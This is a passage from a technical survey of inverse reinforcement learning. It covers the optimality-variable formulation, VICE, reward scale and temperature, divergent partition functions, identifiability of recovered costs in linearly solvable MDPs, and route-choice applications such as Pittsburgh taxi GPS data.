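The probability that the event does *not* happen now matters, so one can no longer drop the variable. Suppose a robot has two steps. One plan keeps the block near the target, with a 0.6 chance of the event at each step. The other moves it through the centre, with chances of 0.9 and then 0.2. The steady plan scores higher under the ALL query, 0.36 to 0.18, and the other scores higher under the ANY query, 0.92 to 0.84. If all four chances were a tenth as large, the steady plan would still score twice as high under ALL, but it would also score higher under ANY, 0.116 to 0.108. The absolute level of the probabilities therefore affects behaviour under ANY.

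Fu and colleagues compared the ANY and ALL queries on a simulated arm that throws a block at a goal, using event probabilities they set by hand. The average distance from the goal was similar, 0.61 for ANY and 0.59 for ALL, but the closest approach was 0.25 for ANY and 0.36 for ALL. This only weakly supports the predicted difference, because there were five runs and each closest approach had a spread of about 0.2.

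### Learning from examples of success

If the event need not happen at every step, the observer no longer needs complete demonstrations. In VICE, a person supplies examples of states in which the event has happened, such as pictures of the finished task, without showing how to get there. The algorithm trains a classifier to distinguish these examples from the states and actions of the current policy, with the fixed form

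$$D(s,a) = \frac{p_\theta(s,a)}{p_\theta(s,a)+\pi(a|s)}$$

It then rewards the policy with log D − log(1 − D), which equals log p_θ − log π, and repeats. The term −log π is the usual entropy bonus.

Fu and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks: steering a point through a maze, walking a four-legged "ant" to a spot three metres away, and pushing a cylinder to a target with a seven-joint arm. The maze and the pushing task used camera images. The algorithm received 1,000 successful states for the maze, 500 for the ant and 10,000 for the pushing task. One baseline trained a classifier once, to tell successful states from those of a random policy, and used it as a fixed reward. Another received the truth, a reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the final distance from the goal, averaged over five runs:

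| Task and query | Classifier trained once | VICE | True event as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, ALL | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Maze, ANY | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Ant, ALL | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Ant, ANY | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pushing, ALL | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pushing, ANY | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

VICE clearly beat the fixed classifier on the ant and pushing tasks, but its lead in the maze is within the spread between runs. It also beat learning from the true event on the two harder tasks. This makes sense because a reward of 0 everywhere outside the goal region doesn't show the learner which way to go, while the learned probability rises gradually toward the goal.

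Both learned rewards come from classifiers trained on the same successes, and they differ mainly in their negative examples. A policy can find states that fool a fixed classifier, but VICE adds those states to the negatives in the next round. This plays a role similar to that of the partition function in exact IRL. The choice between ALL and ANY made almost no difference to VICE's results, so the experiment better supports training the classifier against the current policy's states than treating optimality as a real event. Treating optimality as an event did make it possible to learn from examples of success instead of full demonstrations.

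In *Integration of Imitation Learning using GAIL and Reinforcement Learning using Task-achievement Rewards*, Kinose and Taniguchi (2019) give each step two optimality variables, one for the task and one for resembling the demonstrator. The GAIL classifier supplies the probability of the second. They report that their method learns simulated robot tasks faster than conventional methods. In their equations, conditioning on both variables is the same as adding two rewards, so the variables are again optional. The variables do justify the sum, on the assumption that the two are independent.

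In *A Novel Variational Lower Bound for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gui and Doshi (2023) treat optimality, O_t, as a hidden variable and sum over it. They derive a true lower bound on the likelihood of the trajectories, and their learned policies outscored those of earlier methods on simulated control tasks. But with O_t summed out, that likelihood no longer depends on the reward, so raising the bound only brings two estimates of optimality closer together, one computed from the reward and the other from a classifier that separates the expert's steps from the learner's. The classifier learns to label the expert's steps optimal, so the method still relies on the assumption that every demonstrated step is optimal.

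## Setting the reward scale, the temperature and the bounds

As the walker's route choices showed, the logarithm of a softmax demonstrator's odds between two options gives only d/α, the difference in reward divided by the temperature:

| Better option chosen | d/α |
|---|---|
| 3 times in 4 | 1.1 |
| 9 times in 10 | 2.2 |
| 99 times in 100 | 4.6 |
| 10 times in 10 | no finite estimate |

A reward gap of 2.2 at temperature α = 1 and a gap of 22 at α = 10 predict the same choices. In tasks with many steps, multiplying every reward and the temperature by the same number also multiplies every soft value by that number and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Levine fixes α at 1 and lets the size of the reward set the balance between reward and entropy, with ordinary control as the limit of infinitely large rewards. The scale of a learned reward therefore depends on both how much the demonstrator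 cares and how carefully they choose.

Ratios of rewards do not have this problem, because α cancels. Oyama (2022), in *Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models*, fitted two variants of the softmax route model to GPS records of pedestrians in central Yokohama. One gave a reward of −0.297 for every ten metres of walking and −0.924 for a crosswalk, and the other gave −0.245 and −0.774. The scales differ by almost a fifth, but in both variants a crosswalk is equivalent to 31 or 32 metres of extra walking.

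### Demonstrators who never slip

If the demonstrator picks the same option ten times out of ten, the likelihood of the data is 0.62 at a gap of 3 and 0.94 at a gap of 5. It keeps rising towards 1 as the gap grows, so an optimiser will keep raising the gap unless something limits it. The scale remains uncertain even when the data include a few slips. One slip in 100 choices gives an estimated gap of 4.6, and two give 3.9.

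The usual remedy is to penalise large rewards. With a penalty of half the squared gap, equivalent to a prior with a standard deviation of 1, ten choices out of ten give an estimated gap of 1.63. With a standard deviation of 5, they give 4.10. The estimate depends on the penalty because the likelihood alone keeps rising as the gap grows.

With a penalty, the predictions also depend on the assumed temperature. Without one, an observer who assumes α = 2 instead of α = 1 estimates rewards twice as large and makes the same predictions. With the first penalty above, the estimated gap is 1.63 at α = 1 and 1.57 at α = 2, so the predicted share of better choices falls from 84% to 69%. Doubling the assumed temperature has the same effect on the predictions as quadrupling the penalty.

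Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, state that if a person never errs, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever temperature the observer assumes. Their proof leaves out the normalising sum in the softmax, and the example with two options contradicts their claim. If the person chooses correctly ten times out of ten, then at any finite temperature a reward gap twice the true one fits those choices better than the true gap does, though the estimate still ranks the right option first.

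Mistakes can therefore help an observer infer the reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove that there are problems with one state and two actions in which a perfectly rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while a softmax person's reveals it completely. For example, suppose the first action's reward is higher by 1, 2 or 3. A rational person always takes that action, but a softmax person with α = 1 takes it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time respectively, so an observer who knows α and has enough data can tell the three cases apart.

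### Pooling demonstrators and adding rewards

Suppose an expert picks the better of two roads 99 times in 100 and a novice picks it 75 times in 100, although both care equally about the difference. The novice's temperature is then 4.2 times the expert's. If an observer sees only the expert's choices at one junction and only the novice's at another, and assumes both people have the same temperature, the choice at the expert's junction will seem to matter 4.2 times as much.

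The natural correction is to fit one shared reward and a separate temperature for each demonstrator. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses a baseline of this kind, with temperatures fixed before the reward is fitted, possibly according to how suboptimal each demonstrator is declared to be. The temperatures can also be estimated if the demonstrators face some of the same decisions, since those decisions determine the ratio between their temperatures. In the example with two junctions, the demonstrators share no decisions, so equal skill with unequal stakes fits as well as the truth. Even when they do share decisions, the overall scale of the reward and temperatures remains undetermined.

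In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the temperature varies within one person. A robot asks someone for extra demonstrations that focus on particular features of the task. The model gives each feature its own rationality, or inverse temperature, and uses different values for the initial and extra demonstrations. In the extra ones, rationality is high for the features the robot asked about and low for the rest. If rationality multiplies a feature's weight, one set of demonstrations can determine only the product of the two, so the high and low values must come from outside the data, in this case from knowing what the robot asked.

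The temperature can also change during a trip. One of Oyama's models gives each street its own temperature, which depends on the distance left to the destination through a single parameter estimated from the data. This makes the equation for z nonlinear, because the desirability of the next street is raised to a power, as it was under discounting.

The scale matters most when someone adds a learned reward to another reward. Suppose a designer learns from a demonstrator that the park is better than the road, then adds a penalty of 3 for the park because it is dark. If the demonstrator chose the park 9 times in 10, the learned reward for the park relative to the road is 2.2, so the total is 2.2 − 3 = −0.8 and a robot that maximises it takes the road. If the demonstrator chose the park 99 times in 100, the total is 1.6 and the robot takes the park. But the second demonstrator may not like the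 park any more than the first, and may only have paid more attention. The designer can avoid this problem by expressing both rewards in a common unit, such as minutes of walking, if the demonstrations show how the person trades the park against time.

The same issue can arise inside one system. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a model that learns rewards separately for each region of the world and then joins them into one map. A route that crosses a border adds up rewards from two regions. If drivers in one region choose more noisily, its roads will have smaller learned costs, and routes near the border will tend to use them. Every region started from the same hand-tuned costs, which should reduce the difference but doesn't rule it out.

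### Guessing the temperature wrong

Many methods set the temperature α to 1. Guessing α too high is safer than guessing it too low. Suppose an observer thinks the park is equally likely to be 3 minutes better or 3 minutes worse than the road. The demonstrator really prefers the park but takes it only 70% of the time, which corresponds to α = 3.5. In about one in twenty samples of ten choices, the demonstrator takes the road six times or more. After six road choices and four park choices, an observer who assumes the right temperature gives odds of 5 to 1 that the road is better. An observer who assumes α = 1 gives odds of 403 to 1, and one who assumes α = 10 gives odds of only 1.8 to 1. However, an observer who guesses too high learns more slowly from good data.

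Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that the probability of a person's suboptimal choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed rationality rises.

They tested the effect in grid worlds with simulated people who gave demonstrations, compared pairs of trajectories or stopped a robot partway. In a calibration phase, each simulated person gave feedback five times for each of four known rewards. The observer fitted the temperature to this feedback, then inferred an unknown reward from five further responses. When people were very noisy, the fitted temperature gave much better rewards than the default of α = 1, and nearly as good as knowing the true temperature. When people were less noisy than the default assumed, using the default did little harm.

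Seven people then gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The demonstration controls were deliberately slippery. Fitting the temperature gave better results than the default for demonstrations, but made little difference for comparisons because people answered those almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the algorithm chose which kind of feedback to ask for, because the temperature also affects which kind is more informative. In simulations, demonstrations were more informative for careful people and comparisons for noisy ones.

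The study is small, but the difference between the two kinds of feedback shows that a person's temperature depends on the task and the controls, so measuring it once per person and reusing it everywhere would be a mistake. The calibration also requires people to adopt a goal on request, which Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult outside the laboratory.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the same asymmetry with a Bayesian method, tested on grid-world demonstrators at four levels of rationality, from random to optimal. Overall, it was better to underestimate rationality slightly than to overestimate it. With few demonstrations, the method did best when it assumed a noisier demonstrator than the real one. The method doesn't yet estimate the temperature together with the reward.

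Adjusting the temperature cannot fully correct for systematic errors. Chan and colleagues simulated people with various biases, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence about chance events, and inferred their rewards with a softmax model. The results were often worse than ignoring the behaviour and using the prior. In one grid world, a short-sighted person walks to the nearby reward because the distant one lies beyond their planning horizon. Under the softmax model, this choice implies that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. Inference improved greatly when the model included the right kind of bias, in many cases even with the wrong strength.

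Chan and colleagues fixed the softmax observer's temperature at 0.1, so some of the damage may come from overestimating the demonstrator's rationality. Ghosal and colleagues instead fitted the temperature to similar biases. This helped with short-sightedness and the tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment, but not with optimism or pessimism about chance outcomes. For those two biases, the best-fitting temperature varied more across rewards, so a value calibrated on known rewards did not work well for new ones. Even where fitting helped, the observer often did much worse than one that knew the bias.

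### One nat, one unit of cost

An LMDP seems to avoid the question of scale, because OptV returns definite numbers. In the three-state example, the costs of A and B came out as 1.00 and 1.01. The scale comes from the form of the cost, q + KL, in which one nat of control cost counts exactly as much as one unit of state cost. A demonstrator who minimises q + αKL behaves just like one who minimises q/α + KL, so OptV returns q/α. The same 2,000 transitions would fit state costs of 10 and a control cost of 10 per nat. Dvijotham and Todorov write that in their framework the policy determines the cost uniquely, which is true of the scale only because they fix the price of a nat at 1. (If the control cost stands for the effort of thinking, α is the price of that effort.)

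In continuous problems, this convention ties the control cost, ‖u‖²/2σ² per unit of time, to the noise size σ. A steady push of size 1 has a control cost of 0.5 per unit of time when σ = 1, 2 when σ = 0.5, and 50 when σ = 0.1. The control cost rises as the noise shrinks because the same push then produces movements that are less likely to happen by chance.

For an observer, the noise estimate therefore sets the scale of the cost. In one dimension, the optimal push is

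$$u^*(x) = -\sigma^2 B(x)\,\frac{dv}{dx}$$

so the slope of the value function is −u/(σ²B). An observer who sees the same pushes but assumes half as much noise infers a slope four times as steep.

Dvijotham and Todorov note that scaling q can absorb the link between noise and control cost. Suppose an engineer wants a state cost q' and an energy cost of w‖u‖²/2, with a weight w of their own choosing. Dividing both by wσ² gives the required form, with

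$$q(x) = \frac{q'(x)}{w\sigma^2}$$

Scaling q has two limits. The first is numerical. With w = 1 and σ = 0.1, all costs become 100 times as large, so a state with a remaining cost of 10 has v = 1,000 and z = e^−1000, which rounds to zero in double precision. Todorov warns about this, and the Google Maps model avoids it by working with the logarithm of z throughout. The second is that scaling q adjusts only one number. If a robot arm has one noisy joint and one quiet joint, the model assigns a higher cost to pushing the quiet one, and scaling q does not change the ratio between the two costs.

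### Rewards that must not be positive

The optimality variable has probability exp(r), so r cannot be positive. Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020) make the usual point in *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* that one can scale and centre any bounded reward to meet this condition. Scaling changes the balance between reward and entropy unless α changes with it. Centring subtracts the largest reward from every step. This is harmless only if all trajectories have the same length, because the shift then cancels, as in the previous section.

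Suppose someone gets a reward of 1 per block walked and can go home by a two-block or a four-block route. At α = 1, a softmax over whole routes gives the longer route a probability of 88%. If we subtract 1 from the reward for each block, both routes total 0 and each has a probability of 50%. If we subtract 2 instead, the totals are −2 and −4, and the shorter route has a probability of 88%.

For the same reason, trajectories of varying length carry information about a constant reward. In the three-state example, the observer learned a reward of −1 per step from the demonstrators' average of 2.32 steps. If the observer then subtracted the largest reward from every step in A and B, the reward would be 0 everywhere, and an agent using it would take six steps on average.

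One solution is to make all trajectories equally long. Gleave and Toyer describe finite demonstrations as infinite ones that end in an absorbing state with its own learned reward. In the walking example, we can add two steps at home to the short route. Subtracting 1 from the reward of every step, including those at home, then gives a total of −2 for the short route and 0 for the long one, so the long route again gets 88%. For comparing algorithms, Gleave and Toyer recommend the simpler solution of using only tasks with a fixed number of steps.

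*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for imitation and reward learning, points out that many implementations wrongly give terminal states a value of zero, whatever the learned reward is elsewhere. Its test for this problem has three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or end the episode by moving to the third. In one version each step has a reward of 1, so the agent should keep moving, and in the other each step has a reward of −1, so it should end the episode. An algorithm whose learned rewards are always negative does well on the second version and badly on the first, whatever the demonstrations show.

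*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) finds the same effect with GAIL. When the rewards from its classifier were always positive, the agent never learned the tasks and every episode ran to the time limit. Always-negative rewards worked well in tasks that could end only in success. These rewards produced shorter episodes but fewer successes than rewards that could take either sign in a task where the episode could also end in failure.

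### When the sum over paths is infinite

The three-state example showed that the partition function of maximum entropy IRL can be infinite even when every reward is negative. The threshold is easy to calculate for a state with two ways to stay and one exit to the goal, where every step costs c. There are 2^k paths that stay k times before leaving, and each costs c(k + 1), so

$$Z = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} 2^k e^{-c(k+1)} = \frac{e^{-c}}{1-2e^{-c}} \quad\text{if } c > \log 2$$

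If c is log 2 = 0.69 or less, the sum is infinite. Just above this threshold, the model is extremely sensitive to c:

| Cost per step | Expected number of stays |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 145 |
| 0.69 | infinite |

The threshold also limits the temperature. A reward of −1 per step gives a finite sum only for α below 1.44. In tasks of varying length, an observer who reuses a known reward cannot assume extra noise as a precaution, because above some temperature the model predicts that the demonstrator never gets home.

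An LMDP whose passive dynamics give each of the three options probability 1/3 is much less fragile. The weight of staying is then (2/3)e^−q, which is below 1 for any state cost q above about −0.41.

For the general case, let M be a matrix with one row and one column for each state other than the goal. Its entries are exp(r(x,x')/α) in maximum entropy IRL and p(x'|x)exp(−q(x)) in an LMDP, and zero where no step is possible. If b holds the weights of the steps that lead straight to the goal, then

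$$z = Mz + b = b + Mb + M^2b + \cdots$$

The term M^k b adds up all paths that reach the goal in exactly k + 1 steps. The Google Maps study proves that the sum of the series is finite if the *spectral radius* of M, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1, and infinite if it is above 1. The spectral radius is below 1 whenever every row of M adds up to less than 1, which is easier to check. In an LMDP, the passive probabilities in a row add up to at most 1, so this condition holds whenever every state cost is positive.

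Costs can be negative, although Dvijotham and Todorov assume they never are. In the three-state example, the estimated cost of B was −0.37 when the observer assumed that an uncontrolled agent moves from A to B only 20% of the time. The spectral radius there is 0.30, so the sum is finite and the model works.

Violating the condition does not always produce an error message. With c = 0.5 in the example with two ways to stay, a linear solver returns z = −2.85, a negative desirability with no real logarithm. Applying the equation repeatedly instead makes z grow without limit. In the Google Maps study, the loss in maximum entropy IRL spiked suddenly and training sometimes failed to converge, usually when rewards came close to zero. The model already kept all rewards non-positive, but the example shows that this is not enough. The researchers managed the problem with careful starting values, learning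 rates and stopping rules. They also prove that when the reward is linear in its weights, the weights that give a finite sum form a convex set.

Estimation can fail even when the true reward gives a finite sum, because the search may try weights that do not. Oyama simulated travellers on a small road network who disliked distance but liked high-capacity roads, and fitted the standard model to ten samples of 2,400 trips each. The true weights gave a finite sum, but the estimation failed on all ten samples for this reason. On all the trips together, it succeeded from one of three starting points. With real pedestrians in Yokohama, adding a feature for streets with trees or plants made the standard estimation fail from every starting point Oyama tried.

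Oyama allows only paths with at most a fixed number of steps, so the sum is always finite. With a limit of 15 steps, the method recovered the true weights for all ten simulated samples, even when the search began at weights for which the sum would be infinite without the limit. Limits between 10 and 100 steps gave the same estimates. Oyama also applied the method to the Yokohama data and found that people are willing to walk further along green streets. Snoswell and colleagues also add up only paths below a maximum length. With a limit, however, a traveller's behaviour at the same corner depends on how many steps remain.

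Discounting can be treated as a probability of 1 − γ that the process stops at each step. Under exact inference, this multiplies M by γ, so with γ = 0.9 the threshold in the example falls only from 0.69 to 0.59. When inference holds the dynamics fixed, γ instead multiplies the future soft value, and repeatedly applying the soft Bellman equation converges for any bounded reward if γ < 1.

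## Checking whether the recovered cost is unique

Even when an estimated cost has a fixed scale and a finite sum over paths, many other costs may fit the data equally well. In 2010 Dvijotham and Todorov wrote that in an LMDP the cost and value functions are "uniquely defined given the policy", and they thought this made their algorithms much more useful to neuroscientists. The claim is true of the three-state example but false for some LMDPs, and where it is true, it depends on what the observer assumes about the form of the cost.

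### Constants in the value function

Adding a constant k to v does not change OptV's likelihood. It also leaves the estimated cost of every state except the goal unchanged, because in OptV's formula for q, v(x) rises by k and the logarithm falls by k.

If the task never ends, the formula has an extra term, the average cost per step c, which the transitions don't determine. Suppose an agent tosses the coin forever and an observer sees heads 27% of the time. The observer can work out that q − c is 0.62 for heads and −0.38 for tails. Costs of 1 and 0 fit, with an average of 0.38 per toss including the control cost, but so do costs of 11 and 10, with an average of 10.38. Because the agent can't stop tossing, adding a constant to the cost of every toss doesn't change its behaviour.

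In a discounted problem without a goal, adding k to v adds (1 − γ)k to every cost, so q is again unique only up to a constant. Not knowing the discount factor is a more serious problem, because the transitions determine w = γv, and any γ then gives a valid state cost, w/γ + log Σ p exp(−w). This is why the counts from A and B fit different costs with and without discounting.

### Which states the data can compare

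Suppose that y and y' can both follow the state x. Then

$$\frac{u^*(y|x)}{u^*(y'|x)} = \frac{p(y|x)\,z(y)}{p(y'|x)\,z(y')}$$

The observer can therefore learn only how desirable x's possible next states are relative to each other from departures from x. Two states are *linked* if both can follow the same state. In the three-state example, A and B can both follow A, and A and G can both follow B. These links connect all three states, so v has only one free constant and q is unique. If the states fall into several groups with no links between them, each group has its own free constant.

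The simplest case is a corridor in which a walker moves one step left or right each time and never stands still. From any position, the possible next positions are either all even or all odd, so adding k to v at every even position does not change the walker's predicted behaviour. But it raises the cost given by the formula by k at every even position and lowers it by k at every odd one.

Suppose the corridor has five positions, the walk never ends, and the walker turns left and right equally often. Costs of 0 everywhere fit this behaviour, and so do costs of 0, 2, 0, 2, 0. The walker can't avoid the even positions, however much they cost, because every second step lands on one. Putting a goal with a known cost at position 1 fixes the constant for the odd positions, but not for the even ones.

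*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves when a reward that depends only on the state is unique up to a constant. If actions have deterministic outcomes, or if each state has as many independent actions as possible next states, the reward is unique in this sense exactly when links connect all the states. An LMDP agent can vary the probability of every possible next state, so this condition also applies to it.

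In a connected network where every step can be reversed, the condition holds if the walker can stand still somewhere or if some loop has an odd number of steps, such as a triangle. A square grid with only up, down, left and right moves has neither, since every move goes to a cell of the other colour, as on a chessboard. The 2010 grid world also allowed diagonal moves, which connect cells of the same colour and so create triangles.

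Street networks can leave much more of the cost undetermined. If each state is a road segment, the segments that leave a junction have links only to each other, so every junction has its own free constant. Raising the cost of every segment leaving a junction by k and lowering the cost of every segment entering it by k doesn't change the total cost of any route through the junction. Fitting a few features, such as length and road type, usually rules this out because they can't produce such a pattern. But a feature for metres travelled north, with southward metres counted as negative, has the same total on every route between two given points, so no number of trips will determine its weight.

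A link between states can also be weak. If the corridor walker can stand still at position 3 with a default probability of 10%, and does so in 10 of 100 departures, those departures are the only evidence about odd positions relative to even ones. The standard error of that comparison is then 0.33, however many steps the observer records elsewhere. An estimate that is 0.33 too high shifts the costs of odd and even positions in opposite directions, so the gap between neighbours is off by about 0.67. Weak links can be detected from the matrix of second derivatives that OptV already computes, which has one zero eigenvalue for each group of linked states and a very small one for each weak link. Similarly, Cao and colleagues note that the solutions to their own equations are unstable when the ratio of the largest singular value to the second smallest is large.

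### When the cost can depend on the transition

The ambiguity is much larger if the cost can depend on the action or the next state. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that one can add a certain kind of term to a reward without changing the optimal policy. Take any function Φ of the state, called a *potential*, and set

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\,E_{s'\sim p(\cdot|s,a)}[\Phi(s')]$$

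Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives a short proof for softmax agents. If the soft value of each state rises by Φ(s), the value of each action becomes

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \tilde r(s,a) + \gamma E[V(s') + \Phi(s')] = Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)$$

Every action in a state gains the same amount, so the choice probabilities don't change and the soft value of the state rises by Φ(s), as assumed.

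Cao and colleagues prove that, for a given environment, discount factor and temperature, the only ambiguity in the reward is the choice of value function. For any policy that gives every action some probability, and any function v, exactly one reward makes that policy optimal with v as its value function. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk values, but the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves n free, matching the n values of v.

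In the three-state example, allow each transition to have its own cost ℓ(x,x'). The density-ratio equation becomes

$$-\log\frac{u(x'|x)}{p(x'|x)} = \ell(x,x') + v(x') - v(x)$$

and the observer can choose v(A) and v(B) freely. Three choices give the following costs, all of which fit the behaviour exactly:

| Transition | v(A) = 3.14, v(B) = 1.65 | v = 0 everywhere | v(A) = 1.14, v(B) = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
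| A to A | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| A to B | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| B to A | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| B to G | 1 | −0.7 | 0 |

The first column contains the true costs. The second describes a demonstrator who ignores the future and just prefers some moves to others. The third describes one who moves forward at no cost and dislikes waiting and turning back. Staying in A costs 1 in every column because the potential cancels.

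The three explanations lead to different predictions once the environment changes. Suppose the demonstrator moves by pressing one of two buttons in each state, each cost belongs to a button, and someone swaps the two buttons in A. A demonstrator with the true costs learns the new layout and still goes to B 82% of the time. A demonstrator with the costs in the second column presses the same buttons as before, and so stays in A 82% of the time.

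Observing the demonstrator in a second environment can therefore settle the question. Cao and colleagues prove that two policies for the same reward, under different transition probabilities or discount factors, determine that reward up to a constant if the two problems differ enough. The reward can be written in terms of each policy and its unknown value function, and setting the two expressions equal gives nk equations in 2n unknowns. If the equations have no solution, the two agents did not share a reward. Prediction may require less, since *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that observing environments with linearly independent transition matrices guarantees transfer even when the reward remains partly undetermined.

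A deadline can take the place of a second environment. On the last step, the demonstrator considers only the immediate rewards and a final reward that the observer must know, so its choices show the immediate rewards. Choices on earlier steps then show how much the demonstrator values the states that each action leads to. This requires that the rewards stay the same over time and that the demonstrator can reach every state in the same number of steps. In a deterministic problem where the demonstrator can stand still at the start and reach every state within d steps, any horizon of at least d + 1 steps is enough. The corridor fails again, because the positions the walker can reach in a given number of steps are either all odd or all even. The method also requires many complete runs, because the policy differs from step to step.

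### How the LMDP removes the freedom

An LMDP excludes the second and third columns of the table by assumption. A potential Φ changes the cost of moving from x to x' by Φ(x) − Φ(x'). A state cost must be the same for every x' that can follow x, so Φ must be equal on all of them, and therefore on linked states. If links connect all the states, Φ is constant and has no effect. The only non-constant potential that the assumption allows in the corridor is the alternating shift. Kang states the general result that state-only rewards are unique up to a constant exactly when no non-constant potential gives a term that depends on the state alone.

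The assumption is reasonable for a rat that prefers some places to others, but doubtful for a walker who finds one of two exits steeper. The data can sometimes contradict it. On a grid with eight neighbours per cell, each cell has seven independent frequencies and only one unknown cost, so most behaviour would not fit any state cost. The three-state example has two frequencies and two unknown costs, so every behaviour fits.

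The observer must also know the control cost, since unknown passive dynamics let the cost depend on the next state again. Kohjima and colleagues proved in 2017 that an observer cannot recover both the state cost and the passive dynamics from an LMDP demonstrator's transitions, even with unlimited data, because zero state costs and passive dynamics equal to the demonstrator's behaviour always fit.

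They responded with a Bayesian method for several groups of demonstrators who share the same default probabilities but have different costs. The method uses Gaussian priors on the values and on the logarithms of the default probabilities to choose among the solutions that fit, and it estimates the width of the priors from the data.

They tested it on GPS logs from users of a car navigation app in the Minato-Mirai 21 district of Yokohama, with five days for training and one for testing. They estimated separate cost functions for late morning, afternoon and evening drivers. The method predicted the test day's transitions better than OptV with a uniform default, and better than a version of itself whose default stayed at its random starting value. This suggests that a uniform default doesn't suit these drivers. But better predictions aren't evidence that the estimated costs are right, because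 other pairs of costs and defaults would have predicted the same transitions.

Sharing a default does make one quantity unique without any prior. If two groups have policies u₁ and u₂, the default cancels in u₁/u₂, and the ratio gives the difference between their value functions, Δv = v₁ − v₂, up to the constants discussed above. The difference between their costs follows:

$$q_1(x) - q_2(x) = \Delta v(x) + \log\sum_{x'}u_2(x'|x)\exp(-\gamma\,\Delta v(x'))$$

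The default does not appear in this formula. An observer can therefore find how evening drivers' costs differ from morning drivers' without specifying the default, which is the hardest modelling choice, as long as both groups have the same default and the same γ.

### Choosing one cost from many

When the cost can depend on the action, recent work mostly accepts the ambiguity and looks for a sensible way to choose one solution. Economists have long used an *anchor action*, whose reward the observer fixes in every state. In a well-known model of bus maintenance, the anchor action is replacing the engine. Kang's lecture note shows that the observer can then solve a linear equation for the value function and use it to compute the remaining rewards. In the three-state example, an observer who knows that moving forward costs 1 recovers the first column of the table, while one who sets that cost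 to 0 for convenience gets the third. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction because any behaviour still fits, but fixing its reward at the wrong value can lead to wrong predictions in a new environment.

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the set of consistent rewards with a system of linear equations and searches that set for a sparse or low-rank reward. Preferring sparsity would give the wrong costs in the example, because the third column has two zeros and the true costs have none. *Learning true objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) instead uses reward features as prior knowledge. This helps unless some combination of the features is itself a potential term, like the metres travelled north.

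*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects a reward by least squares and proves how quickly an estimate from finite data approaches it. The guarantee concerns the selected reward, which need not be the demonstrator's. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for rewards linear in features, the squared error in the feature weights shrinks as 1/n in the number of demonstrations n. They scale the error in each direction by the curvature of the objective, so errors in directions that the data cannot determine count as zero. They also extend the result on potentials to continuous states and actions, where the reward can also take any value in regions that the demonstrator never visits.

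### A checklist

Before interpreting a recovered LMDP cost, an observer can go through these steps:

1. List the possible next states of every state under the default, link those that share a predecessor, and count the groups. If there is more than one, look for data from a layout with more links, or report only the totals and differences that the free constants don't affect.
2. Repeat the count with only the states that the demonstrators left often, and check the second derivatives for eigenvalues close to zero.
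3. If the task has no end, report costs relative to one another. If it has discounting, say where γ came from and try another value.
4. Ask whether some moves need more effort than others from the same state. If so, include the effort in the default, or let the cost depend on the action and obtain data from a second environment.
5. Say how the default was chosen, and whether any evidence for it comes from outside the demonstrations.
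6. With features, check that no combination of them adds the same total to every route between two points.

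## Applying the method to drivers' route choices

Road networks suit these methods because driving involves little of the randomness that caused trouble with the gamble and the park gate. A driver who turns left ends up on the street to the left. Exact inference and inference with fixed dynamics therefore give the same answer. The states are road segments, the actions are the turns at the end of each segment, and the destination is an absorbing state that costs nothing. The cost of a segment is a weighted sum of its features, such as its length and road type, and the analyst wants to learn the weights. (The analyst still has to decide whether extra exits make a junction attractive.)

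### Pittsburgh taxis, 2008

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles around Pittsburgh in 12 weeks. They matched the traces to a network of over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 turns, and split them into about 13,000 trips wherever a cab had stopped for long enough. They dropped roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, and used about 1,850 trips for training and 7,403 for testing.

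The model describes each route with 22 numbers: the miles driven in each category of road type, speed and number of lanes, and the count of each kind of turn. Because the weights belong to these features, they also apply to streets that no cab visited. Ziebart and colleagues expressed the learned costs in seconds by fixing interstate driving at 65 miles per hour, or 55 seconds a mile. On this scale, every segment adds 1.4 seconds regardless of its length, so 50 extra segments add 70 seconds to a route's cost.

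For each test trip, the models received the origin and destination and had to predict the route:

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Routes that matched for at least 90% of the distance | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Softmax over actions, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Softmax over actions, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
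| Maximum entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

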